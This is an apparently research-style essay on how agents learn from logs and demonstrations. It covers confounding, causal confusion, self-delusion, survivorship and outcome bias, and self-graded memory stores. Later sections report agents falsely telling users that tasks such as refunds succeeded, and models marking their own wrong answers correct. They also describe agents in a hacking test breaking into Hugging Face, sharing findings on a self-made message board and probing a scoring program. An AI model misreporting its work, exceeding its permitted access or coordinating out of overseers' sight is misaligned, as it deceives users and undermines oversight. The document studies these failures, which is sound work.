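These gains don't prove that an agent's own alternatives are better than someone else's. The agents saw the results of actions that the imitators never saw, so the gains could come from the extra information rather than from the agents choosing the actions themselves. A fairer test would compare these agents with one that received the same number of alternatives from a different model. One likely advantage of an agent's own alternatives is that they include the mistakes it tends to make.

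Simply labelling these alternatives as worse than the expert's actions was less effective. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to prefer the expert's action in each pair, without learning from what either action led to. It scored 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, above imitation but below both of their methods. These scores come from the best point in training, which collapsed within tens of steps. The label can also be wrong, since an alternative sometimes works as well as the expert's choice. This may partly explain why self-reflection did best with only two to four alternatives per situation, while world modelling kept improving with more.

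The approach also requires returning to the point where the expert made a decision and taking a different action. This is easy in a simulated shop, but on a live server the fault is gone once an engineer has fixed it, and recreating it to try a worse repair would cause more downtime.

In three environments that do supply a reward, Zhang and colleagues followed each kind of training with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents that had already tried alternatives consistently did better than agents that had only imitated. Models that skipped the demonstrations did worst on every task, and their training was unstable. The models were small and the training short, so this doesn't refute Silver's plan to do without imitation. But even the models that skipped the demonstrations had already learned language from human text, and Silver's system is supposed to learn without such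 text.

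## Can a record show what a different action would have done?

Once an engineer has restarted a server, nobody can find out whether failing over would have fixed the same fault. The log has only one result per fault, so a learner can compare remedies only by comparing different faults. The comparison is misleading if the engineers chose different remedies for different kinds of fault.

At the example company, they did. The engineers could see how severe a fault was, but the log has no field for severity. Suppose the company later works it out for every restart and fail-over:

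| Remedy | Mild faults fixed | Severe faults fixed | All faults fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | 598 of 650 (92%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 658 of 800 (82.25%) |
| Fail-over | 48 of 50 (96%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 153 of 200 (76.5%) |

Failing over succeeds more often than restarting on both mild and severe faults, yet restarting succeeds more often overall. This is Simpson's paradox. It happens here because mild faults, which either remedy usually fixes, accounted for about 81% of the restarts but 25% of the fail-overs.

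A fair comparison applies both remedies to the same mix of faults, 70% mild and 30% severe. Restarting would then fix $0.7\times92\%+0.3\times40\%=76.4\%$ of them, and failing over would fix $0.7\times96\%+0.3\times70\%=88.2\%$.

Severity is a hidden confounder: it influenced both the engineers' choice and the result, but it is missing from the log. If $u$ stands for severity, the two ways of calculating a success rate are

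$$P(r=1\mid a)=\sum_u P(r=1\mid u,a)\,P(u\mid a),$$

$$P(r=1\mid do(a))=\sum_u P(r=1\mid u,a)\,P(u).$$

The first formula gives the success rate among the faults that engineers chose to treat with action $a$. The second gives the rate if someone used $a$ on every fault, but it is correct only if no other hidden fact affected both the engineers' choice and the outcome. For example, if the most skilled engineers preferred to fail over, some of the 88.2% might be due to their skill.

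### Why more data and pessimism don't help

With ten times as many faults of the same kind, the log would contain 6,580 successes in 8,000 restarts and 1,530 in 2,000 fail-overs. The success rates would be the same, but the learner would be more confident in the wrong answer.

Pessimism doesn't help either, because it guards against errors from small samples, and these samples are large enough. In the larger log, the lower bounds would rise from about 80% to 81.5% for restarting and from about 71% to 75% for failing over. Even the original lower bound for restarting is above 76.4%, the rate the company would actually get by always restarting. A learner that always restarts would therefore fix fewer faults than the engineers, who fixed 81.1% of these 1,000.

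Off-policy evaluation goes wrong for the same reason. It estimates 76.5% for a policy that always fails over, but would estimate 88.2% if the log recorded severity. The learner can't detect the problem from the log alone, because the same totals could have come from a company where severity made no difference.

An imitator that cannot see how severe a fault is will copy how often the engineers used each remedy, but not their judgement about when to use it. If it restarts in 80% of cases and switches to a backup in the other 20%, it will fix about 78.8% of faults.

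### Causal confusion

A learner can also be wrong about why an expert acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the demonstrations, so the network may learn to brake only when the light is on. A network that has learned this won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the network brakes.

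The learner here has too much information, rather than too little as with the server log. Testing the network on more of the expert's driving wouldn't expose the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in that data too.

De Haan and colleagues let learners see the expert's previous action in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. These learners predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new demonstrations. But they needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as learners that saw random noise or an unmarked screen instead, or never did. The paper also cites an experiment in a realistic driving simulator. Networks that saw the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than networks that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

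Sometimes the records alone can fix this, if someone knows which cue to distrust. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets only the previous action and never needs to act during training. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) trained simulated agents to cross a maze with a compass whose readings were confounded. As the confounding grew stronger, the success rate of behavioural cloning fell to zero. The strength of the confounding did not change the task for methods that left the compass out, and one of them succeeded in 46.8–58.9% of attempts on the larger maze. On the smaller maze with weak confounding, however, one ordinary method beat its causal version, 80.5% to 76.6%.

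### Self-delusion

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different mistake, which happens while the agent is acting. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of this expert correctly learns to expect a prize in whichever box the expert opens.

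Now the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks at random, as it should, but then treats its choice as if the expert had made it. As a result, it assigns a probability of one to finding the prize, when the actual chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

On the server, an agent that failed over without knowing the severity could make the same mistake by concluding that the fault is probably severe, because 75% of fail-overs in the log were for severe faults. But its own choice is not evidence of severity, so the probability is still 30%.

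The researchers tested this with a choice between five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by six:

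$$\frac{0.6}{0.1}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}=2.$$

A losing play has therefore doubled the odds. This model settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs of twenty plays each. A version that learned only from the results of its plays found the best machine in all three runs. Three runs is a small sample, but the calculation explains the result.

Self-delusion does little harm when the agent can observe enough to work out what the expert knew. For cases where it can't, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act during training and then having an expert who knows the hidden fact reveal what they would have done. This resembles DAgger, but here the expert is needed even if the agent can predict the recorded actions perfectly.

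A fixed set of demonstrations can't replace this expert. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the trajectory no longer applies. Another trajectory may begin with the agent's choice, but the hidden fact may have been different there. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and results would have this problem. The researchers left it open.

### Whether current language-model agents make these mistakes

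*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) provides good evidence of something close to causal confusion. It tested four memory systems, each with three recent language models. In one example, the agent has to heat an object. Its memory store returns past trajectories that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The type of task determines both the retrieved text and the right action, but the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever the retrieved text mentions one.

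All four systems raised accuracy on ordinary tasks but also made the agents much more likely to act on misleading patterns. The agents were usually misled most by patterns that the researchers attributed to an unrecorded cause. With Llama 4 and a system called G-Memory, the rate of spurious reasoning on household tasks was 57.6% for these patterns and 41.9% for patterns with a recorded common cause. The attribution is uncertain because the researchers inferred a hidden cause when two things went together and the record didn't explain why.

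The researchers also tried to correct the stores. Reweighting, which gives less weight to things that often occur together, only reduced the 57.6% to 54.8%. Their own method, CAMEL, reduced it to 38.3% and raised accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0%. CAMEL subtracts from each entry's embedding whatever the entries written at the same step have in common, then favours entries whose match doesn't depend on that shared context. CAMEL makes an agent harder to mislead, but it doesn't estimate what a different action would have achieved.

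There seems to be no direct test of self-delusion in current language-model agents. The closest evidence comes from *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. A model might do this because it treats its own failed call as an expert's choice, but language models also tend to repeat any sentence already in their context, which alone could explain the result. A direct test would compare what a model infers from its own random choice with what it infers from an informed expert's choice. Training by trial and error, which many current models also receive, should weaken self-delusion because it rewards actions for their results.

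### Recording the reasons

If the log had included severity, the company could have calculated the 88.2% from existing records. Ortega and colleagues conclude more generally that imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions.

People can't always state their reasons for an action, but recordings sometimes contain other evidence of them. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of human gaze during demonstrations to reduce causal confusion in behavioural cloning. Reasons that someone adds later are less reliable for this purpose. For example, self-reflection, as Zhang and colleagues use it, can show why the expert's action was better but not what the expert knew when choosing it.

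Even if the log records severity, an agent that can't see the severity when it acts can't choose as the engineers did. Language models have a similar problem when they learn from a copy of themselves that has been given the correct answer. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model that continued from its own failed partial solutions reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 77% for the copy. The small model can't in general close this gap by imitation, because at best it learns an average of what the copy would do across all the answers the copy might have seen.

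*PAST* (2026) shows that a student may learn little from a perfect teacher. Suppose the task is to write ten binary digits that are all the same. A student that picks each digit at random succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher looks up the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends it at every position. A teacher that followed this advice would always succeed. But the student doesn't know its last digit in advance, so at every position the advice is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the student learns to keep picking at random.

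*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, therefore considers extra information riskier the more it presupposes the solution. By this standard, "the disk test failed, so I failed over" is a more useful log entry than "failing over was the right fix".

### Randomising some choices

Randomising removes the link between severity and the choice of remedy, even if nobody records severity. Suppose software chooses between a restart and a fail-over at random, as Azure's Narya does with its preventive actions, for 400 faults. On average, restarts would fix about 153 of 200 faults and fail-overs about 176. The difference is roughly three times its standard error, so these 400 faults would probably be enough to identify the better remedy. The old log would not be, however many faults it contained.

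In this example, choosing at random would fix slightly more faults than the engineers did, 82.3% against 81.1%, though the company couldn't know this beforehand. The engineers would have to accept the random choice, because the bias would return if they overruled it whenever a fault looked severe. To be safe, the company could randomise only for mild faults, but it would then learn nothing new about severe ones, where the choice matters most.

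### Bounding the bias

Without an experiment, the company can still calculate limits on how many faults each remedy would have fixed if the engineers had used it every time. Restarts fixed 658 of the 1,000 faults. For the 200 faults where the engineers failed over, a restart might have fixed none or all of them. If we ignore chance variation, restarting every server would have fixed between 65.8% and 85.8% of the faults. The same calculation for failing over gives 15.3% to 95.3%. These ranges overlap too much to show which remedy is better.

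An assumption can narrow the ranges. Suppose the engineers confirm that the faults they failed over on were, on average, harder to fix by either method. The range for restarting then becomes 65.8–82.25% and the range for failing over becomes 76.5–95.3%, though these are reliable only if the engineers are right. The ranges still overlap slightly, but a pessimistic learner that compared their low ends would now choose to fail over.

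### Intervening at test time

An agent that can act can test its theories about the expert. de Haan and colleagues' method works like this:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it can act with any subset.
2. Run the network with different subsets and record the total reward each time.
3. Estimate from these rewards which inputs help, and keep only those.

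The method found the true causes within tens of runs on the two control tasks. It can also ask the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. This approach needed far fewer questions than DAgger did on the control tasks, but it didn't work on the Atari games. The researchers had planted the misleading cue themselves, and they say more realistic settings remain to be tested.

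*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses control over a system's starting state to find and remove inputs that don't influence the expert. The method needs no rewards or further questions to the expert. Under certain assumptions, it never removes an input that does influence the expert, but the paper tests it on only two simple control systems.

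On a live server, interventions like these risk downtime, as would the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to run.

### Returning to a saved state

When a task runs entirely on a computer, an agent can sometimes go back and try the other action. *DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that develop scientific hypotheses, mainly in the life sciences. The system links each hypothesis to the earlier version it revises and stores the evidence, drafts and assessments. This produces a family tree of hypotheses, but according to the paper, the tree doesn't show how a different revision would have turned out. Replaying recorded searches has the same limit. If the record doesn't show what followed from an alternative, the system has to restore a compatible state and run the alternative from there.

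The family tree also can't show how much each agent contributed. When three agents produce a hypothesis, the system gives 20% of the credit to the one that coordinated the work, 40% to the one that published the hypothesis and 40% to the one that did supporting work. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are a fixed rule, not an estimate of how much worse the hypothesis would have been without each agent.

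After two rounds of improvement, an automated judge's average score for the hypotheses rose from 4.86 to 5.39, although the scores for importance and novelty fell. The share of episodes spent developing or repairing existing hypotheses rose from 77.5% to 91.7%. The model's training had also changed, so these figures alone can't show whether the same system would have produced worse hypotheses with fewer revisions.

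## What records leave out

A record can be wrong or incomplete even about the actions people did take. An agent that reads "failed over, fault fixed" in the server log usually can't go back and inspect the server. It has to take the engineer's word, as people do for most of what they know about history or distant places. Philosophers call such evidence testimony, and they disagree about what entitles anyone to believe it.

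David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we trust testimony because we have found that reports usually match the facts, and that we should trust it only as far as that experience supports. C. A. J. Coady replied in *Testimony* (1992) that one person's own checks cover too small a fraction of the reports that person believes to justify this trust. If Hume meant everyone's combined experience, the argument is circular, because each of us knows about most of that experience only through testimony. Coady concluded that testimony is as basic a source of knowledge as perception or memory, and that we may believe it until we have a reason not to.

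On Hume's view, the company's agent should test a sample of the log, perhaps by repeating some repairs on a spare machine, before it relies on the rest. On Coady's view, it can start by believing the log and watch for signs of trouble, such as contradictory entries. Neither policy reveals missing entries, because both check only the entries that exist. A collection of reports can therefore mislead even if every report in it is true.

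### Failures that disappear

Suppose some companies adopt a bold practice and others a cautious one. Half of the bold companies gain 10. The other half lose 20 and go out of business, so they drop out of the record. The cautious companies always gain 2.

| Practice | Average in the record | True average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 10 | −5 |
| Cautious | 2 | 2 |

The record is misleading even if it includes some of the failures. If a share $k$ of the failed companies stays in it, the recorded average for the bold practice is

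$$\frac{10-20k}{1+k},$$

which is above 2 until $k$ reaches 4/11. The bold practice therefore looks better unless the record includes more than about 36% of its failures.

Pessimism doesn't help when all the failures are missing from the record, because every bold company that survived gained 10. A larger record of the same kind doesn't help either, just as it doesn't help with a hidden confounder.

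The record can favour the bold practice even when the two practices are equally good. If the failed companies had lost 6 instead of 20, both practices would have a true average of 2, but the record would still show 10 for the bold practice and 2 for the other. Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that risky practices can seem to improve performance among survivors even if they make no difference across all firms.

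In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes how Denrell got the idea. At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the speaker said they were unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly also required these qualities, since someone without them would give up or run out of money sooner. He adds that failures can disappear even when companies survive, because many change their approach and information about the old one becomes scarce.

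Designers of agent memory have often removed failures deliberately. Ouyang and colleagues criticise earlier systems for storing only successful routines. If the company did this with its server log, the store would contain 658 restarts, 153 fail-overs and 4 restores from backup, all successful, so every remedy would appear to have a 100% success rate. An agent could still copy these examples, but it could not tell from them which remedy succeeds most often.

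### First results that end the search

Failures can also have too much influence if they stop people from trying again. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

A learner that overrates an action keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake from the results. One that underrates an action avoids it, and so gets no new results that could correct the estimate. Errors caused by chance therefore don't cancel out, and those that remain are mostly underestimates.

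For example, suppose an old repair method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. Each agent tries the new method, counts +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and permanently returns to the old method as soon as its total falls below zero. If an agent would otherwise keep using the new method indefinitely, the chance that it eventually gives up is $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds, so most agents would reject the better method.

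A shared store can correct this bias, depending on what it keeps. Suppose 1,000 of these agents make up to three attempts each, and about 400 fail the first time and stop. On average, the group makes 2,200 attempts and succeeds in 1,320 of them, which is exactly 60%. But if each agent reports only its average score, the mean of those scores is −0.12 instead of the true average of +0.2, because agents that stopped after one attempt count as much as those that made three. The company should therefore store individual attempts, since the agents' verdicts would still contain the bias.

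*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even when a learner chooses an apparently inferior option less often instead of avoiding it completely. The bias also affects learners that update their beliefs by the rules of probability, in that most of them underestimate the option's value.

It isn't clear how often language-model agents behave like this. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that a language model would drop an idea after the first negative result, and that the system once lost a night of computing time because it had stopped trying. These are observations from running the system, and the paper doesn't give a measured rate. *OdysseyArena* (2026) gives counts from 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at long interactive tasks. In 38 of them, the agent settled too early on a poor strategy.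 That fits the hot stove effect, but it could also mean that the agent never tried anything else. In 13, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite being told that they had failed, which is the opposite of the hot stove effect. The counts cover only failures, so they don't show how often an agent settled early and still succeeded.

### Judging a decision by its result

People who write a case report usually know how the case ended, and this affects what they write. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those who were told an outcome thought it had been more likely beforehand than those who weren't, an effect called hindsight bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found a related outcome bias in 1988. For example, people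 rated the same decision to perform a risky operation as better when the patient survived than when the patient died.

Hindsight bias may lead someone writing up an outage to describe the warning signs as obvious and leave out the signs that pointed the other way. Outcome bias can then lead readers to draw the wrong lesson from the report. As Denrell told Krakovsky, people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly.

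Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether agents write such lessons. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each had two tools that cost the same, and a log showed that one had worked 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. It went as follows:

1. A scripted agent picks the better tool because it is more reliable, and the tool either works or fails with a temporary error.
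2. A language model reads this attempt and writes a lesson, using ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes.
3. A new session of the same model reads the full log, the result of the last attempt and the lesson. It then chooses a tool for the next run.

The new session already contains all the evidence in the lesson, so a model that knew this would ignore the lesson. But when the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% after reading either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success.

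The eleven models varied widely around the average. Six clearly showed the effect. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. A lesson could also mislead a model without being wrong. In three published examples, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, but the model in the next session applied it to its first choice of tool in a new run.

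Some of the switching may have been reasonable, because a model could suspect that the better tool had broken unless the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points with that statement and about 18 without it.

Lucky successes did much less harm. After the worse tool had worked by luck, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This may be because ReasoningBank's instructions for failures assume that the agent did something wrong. When Nakayashiki added a request to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, the 11.6% fell to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change has been tested on a tool that has actually broken, where "nothing needs to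 change" would be the wrong lesson.

Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting the results, which makes selective reporting less likely. But the tasks were artificial, language models did most of the work on the study, and nobody has replicated it. The models could also check each lesson against a complete log. An agent with only the lesson might be misled more often, but the experiment didn't test this.

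### Skill that people can't write down

Some knowledge never gets into a report because the person who has it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

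An experienced engineer might sense that a server is about to fail from a pattern in its response times that she couldn't describe. Her case report will record that she switched to a backup server, but not how she knew she should. A demonstration can preserve more of this skill. If the recording includes the response times, an agent trained by behavioural cloning may learn the pattern without anyone describing it. It can't if she relied on something the recording leaves out, such as the sound of a fan.

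Agents' records have similar gaps. A language model's skill is in its weights, and a lesson contains only what the model can express in text. The record may also leave out much of what the agent saw. Web pages are long, so Ouyang and colleagues use the agent's reasoning in place of the pages it visited. If the agent misread a page, the model that writes the lesson may receive only the misreading.

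### Outcomes that nobody checked

A log with outcomes is useful only if the outcomes are right. In a benchmark, a program can check them against known answers. An agent at work often has no such check, so it relies on a model to judge its own attempts, as ReasoningBank does. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Meta that can use five memory systems, including a version of ReasoningBank.

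In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tested such judgements by having models answer factual questions, grade their own answers and store the answers and grades. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. They warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they didn't determine the true answers in the same way for each model.

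The effect on a store depends on how hard the questions are. Let $e$ be the share of questions the agent gets wrong, $\ell$ the share of its wrong answers that it marks as correct, and $s$ the share of its right answers that it marks as correct. The share of recorded successes that are really failures is

$$\frac{e\ell}{e\ell+(1-e)s}.$$

With GPT-5.4's $\ell$ of 0.41 and an assumed $s$ of 0.9, about 10% of the agent's recorded successes are false if it gets 20% of the questions wrong. This share rises to 31% if it gets half wrong and 65% if it gets 80% wrong. The record is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where the agent most needs help.

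A second model may not catch the first one's mistakes, because it may make the same ones. When GPT-5.4 graded Claude Haiku's answers, its grades correlated with the truth at only 0.29, compared with 0.76 for a checker that looked up outside evidence. Self-graded records can still be better than none. On a test of writing database queries, an agent without a memory got 52.4% right, one with self-graded memories got 54.0%, and one that also marked down suspicious memories got 56.9%.

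In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared what agents claimed to have done with the state of the system afterwards. The data included 1,730 failed attempts at customer-service tasks by eight model families. In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely reported success in 45–48% of their failures, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. The rate was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This may have discouraged false claims, but with only one such set of tasks, it's hard to rule out other reasons.

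The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason at length, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking. On AppWorld, false claims made up 75.8% of the failures in which the agent reported a result, but that figure comes from older models and only two agent designs.

Advani then used five language models as judges to tell false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best judge rated the false one as more likely to have failed 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to rate attempts as successful when the agent sounded confident. By the same measure, a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 83% on new tasks. Reviewing the 10% of attempts that the classifier ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but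 half of the attempts the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

ReasoningBank still performed well when labels were occasionally wrong, but that is weaker evidence that it would perform well with a judge that keeps making the same mistake as the agent. The company can avoid much of the problem by checking outcomes on the servers themselves, for example by testing each one an hour after the repair, instead of relying on the agent's closing message.

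### What near-miss reporting corrects

People may not record their own mistakes for fear of being punished. Aviation has dealt with this better than most industries. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to the public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports to bring cases, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

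Pilots' reports add some failures that would otherwise be missing from the record. They also reduce outcome bias, because many describe near misses, events that could have caused an accident but didn't. If two aircraft pass too close to each other and land safely, a log of outcomes would list two successful flights. A near-miss report records the same event as a warning, and the pilot can explain in it what she saw and why she acted as she did.

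However, NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more likely to report than others. It also doesn't verify most of what the reports contain. Reporters know how the event ended, so hindsight can bias their accounts, and they can describe only what they noticed, so their accounts can leave out tacit knowledge.

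### Reports about AI agents

A company may have commercial or legal reasons to say little about its AI agent's failures, even though the agent itself doesn't fear losing a licence. Even without such reasons, finding out what happened can take weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Philip and colleagues, agents that were supposed to work independently had created a message board and used it to share what they found.

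The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anyone who wrote a case report from the first disclosure therefore couldn't have included this. The detailed reports, from OpenAI and from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Part of that delay was due to careful investigation, and one incident can't show how long such reports usually take. But other companies running similar tests in the meantime couldn't yet learn from the full account.

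The outside investigation had to work out the agents' motives as well as their actions. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. A company that knew only about the break-in might guard its answer keys more closely and leave the scoring program unchanged.

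## Do others' failures teach as much as their successes?

An agent might learn less from failures than from successes, even if the server log contained every failure. How much less depends largely on how many other actions could still work.

### What a failure rules out

Suppose a new kind of fault has 20 possible repairs, exactly one of which works, and the agent has no evidence about which. If it reads that an engineer tried one without success, the chance that any given one of the other 19 is right rises only from 5% to 5.3%. If it reads that one worked, it can rule out the other 19. With just two possible repairs, a failure is as useful as a success, because it leaves only one candidate.

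Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If one of $k$ equally likely candidates works, the first report is worth

$$\log_2 k\ \text{ bits for a success},\qquad \log_2\frac{k}{k-1}\ \text{ bits for a failure}.$$

With 20 candidate repairs, one of which works, a success gives 4.3 bits of information and a failure gives 0.07, a ratio of about 58 to 1. With two candidates, either result gives one bit. Failures partly make up for the difference by being more common. A random first guess among the 20 repairs fails 95% of the time, so failures provide about a quarter of the information gained from that guess on average.

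A failure teaches more than a success when almost everything works. If 19 of the 20 repairs are safe and one erases the data, a single report of lost data identifies the dangerous repair, while a report of a safe repair rules out only one of the 20.

A failure is more useful when the record shows where the attempt went wrong. In the ten-step repair described earlier, only one of 59,049 sequences of actions works. A record that shows only that an attempt failed rules out one sequence. If it also shows that the attempt hit a dead end at the fourth step, the first three actions must have been right and the fourth wrong, so only 1,458 sequences remain.

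An explanation can narrow the search too, but it can also mislead. Suppose the engineer's report attributes the failure to a dead disk, and ten of the 20 repairs need a working disk. If the engineer is right, each of the other ten repairs has a 10% chance of working. If the engineer is wrong, the agent may discard the one repair that works.

### Surgeons and rocket launches

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), KC, Staats and Gino used ten years of data on 71 heart surgeons, who performed more than 6,500 operations with a new, minimally invasive technique. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died. The data begin soon after the technique came into use, so they cover most of the surgeons' learning from the start.

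Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but they learned more from the failures of colleagues in the same organisation than from those colleagues' successes. Colleagues' failures also seemed to help surgeons learn from their own failures.

Most heart patients survive, so deaths are rarer and may be more informative. But rarity can't explain why surgeons learned less from their own patients' deaths, which are also rare. KC and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-image. A surgeon may blame the severity of the illness when her own patient dies, but blame a colleague's technique when the colleague's patient dies. It isn't clear that this explanation applies to a language model reading a log.

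Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They found that these organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and lost the knowledge from failures more slowly. Some of this benefit may come from the investigation rather than the failure itself, since a successful launch rarely gets as much attention. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

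This kind of research also has a statistical problem. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, applied a standard method to random data in which nobody could have learned anything, and the method still showed strong evidence of learning from failure. For example, suppose many firms launch two rockets each, a coin toss decides every launch, and an analyst compares each firm's results before and after a failure. Only firms whose first launch failed have a launch after a failure, and half of those second launches succeed, so their success rate appears to rise from 0% to 50%.

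Bennett and Snyder used improved methods and found no direct evidence of learning from failure in liver transplants. They cite the launch study, but that doesn't prove its result wrong. The coin example concerns an organisation's own failures, so it doesn't directly explain what the surgeons learned from their colleagues.

Even if organisations learn from failure, AI agents may find it harder to do so. Schulze, Barlow and Angus write in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most of the evidence comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Agents often fail at difficult tasks, and it may be unclear which of many steps caused the failure.

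### Conflicting results with agents

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons from failed attempts helped more overall than lessons from successful ones. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found the same, although the lessons from failures were also riskier.

Two other papers seem to cast doubt on the value of learning from failures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, found that agents with only failures to learn from seldom improved on new tasks. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, improved an agent by deleting its lessons about failures. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found that ReasoningBank did best with lessons from both successes and failures.

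| Study | Model and tasks | No lessons | Failure lessons removed | Only failure lessons | All lessons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allard and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, phone apps | 48.3% | 49.9% | 58.9% | 56.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated science experiments | 83.7 | Lowest of the three | In between | 94.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B, four kinds of task | – | Largest gains | Little or no gain in most tests | Smaller gains |
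| Ji and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, online shopping | 0.186 | 0.391 | Not tested | 0.335 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, shopping websites | 39.0% | 46.5% | Not tested | 49.7% |

The percentages are success rates, Lee and colleagues' figures are scores out of 100, and Ji and colleagues' are average rewards between 0 and 1. The rows are not comparable with each other, but each shows one team's results with different lessons.

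### Which failures the agent learns from

Allard and colleagues collected lessons from 244 tasks on eight simulated phones and tested them on two others, which had the same apps but different contacts, files and appointments. The agent had the result of each attempt, success or failure, and wrote an analysis and a guideline that described when to apply it and what to do. For each new task, a language model picked the 20 most relevant lessons.

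The advantage of failures came entirely from tasks that required searching for information. On these, the agent succeeded 67.9% of the time with lessons from failures, 53.6% with no lessons and 47.6% with lessons from successes. Allard and colleagues think the failures helped it avoid ineffective ways of searching. On tasks that required a series of actions, the agent did slightly better with lessons from successes (52.1%) than with lessons from failures (50.0%).

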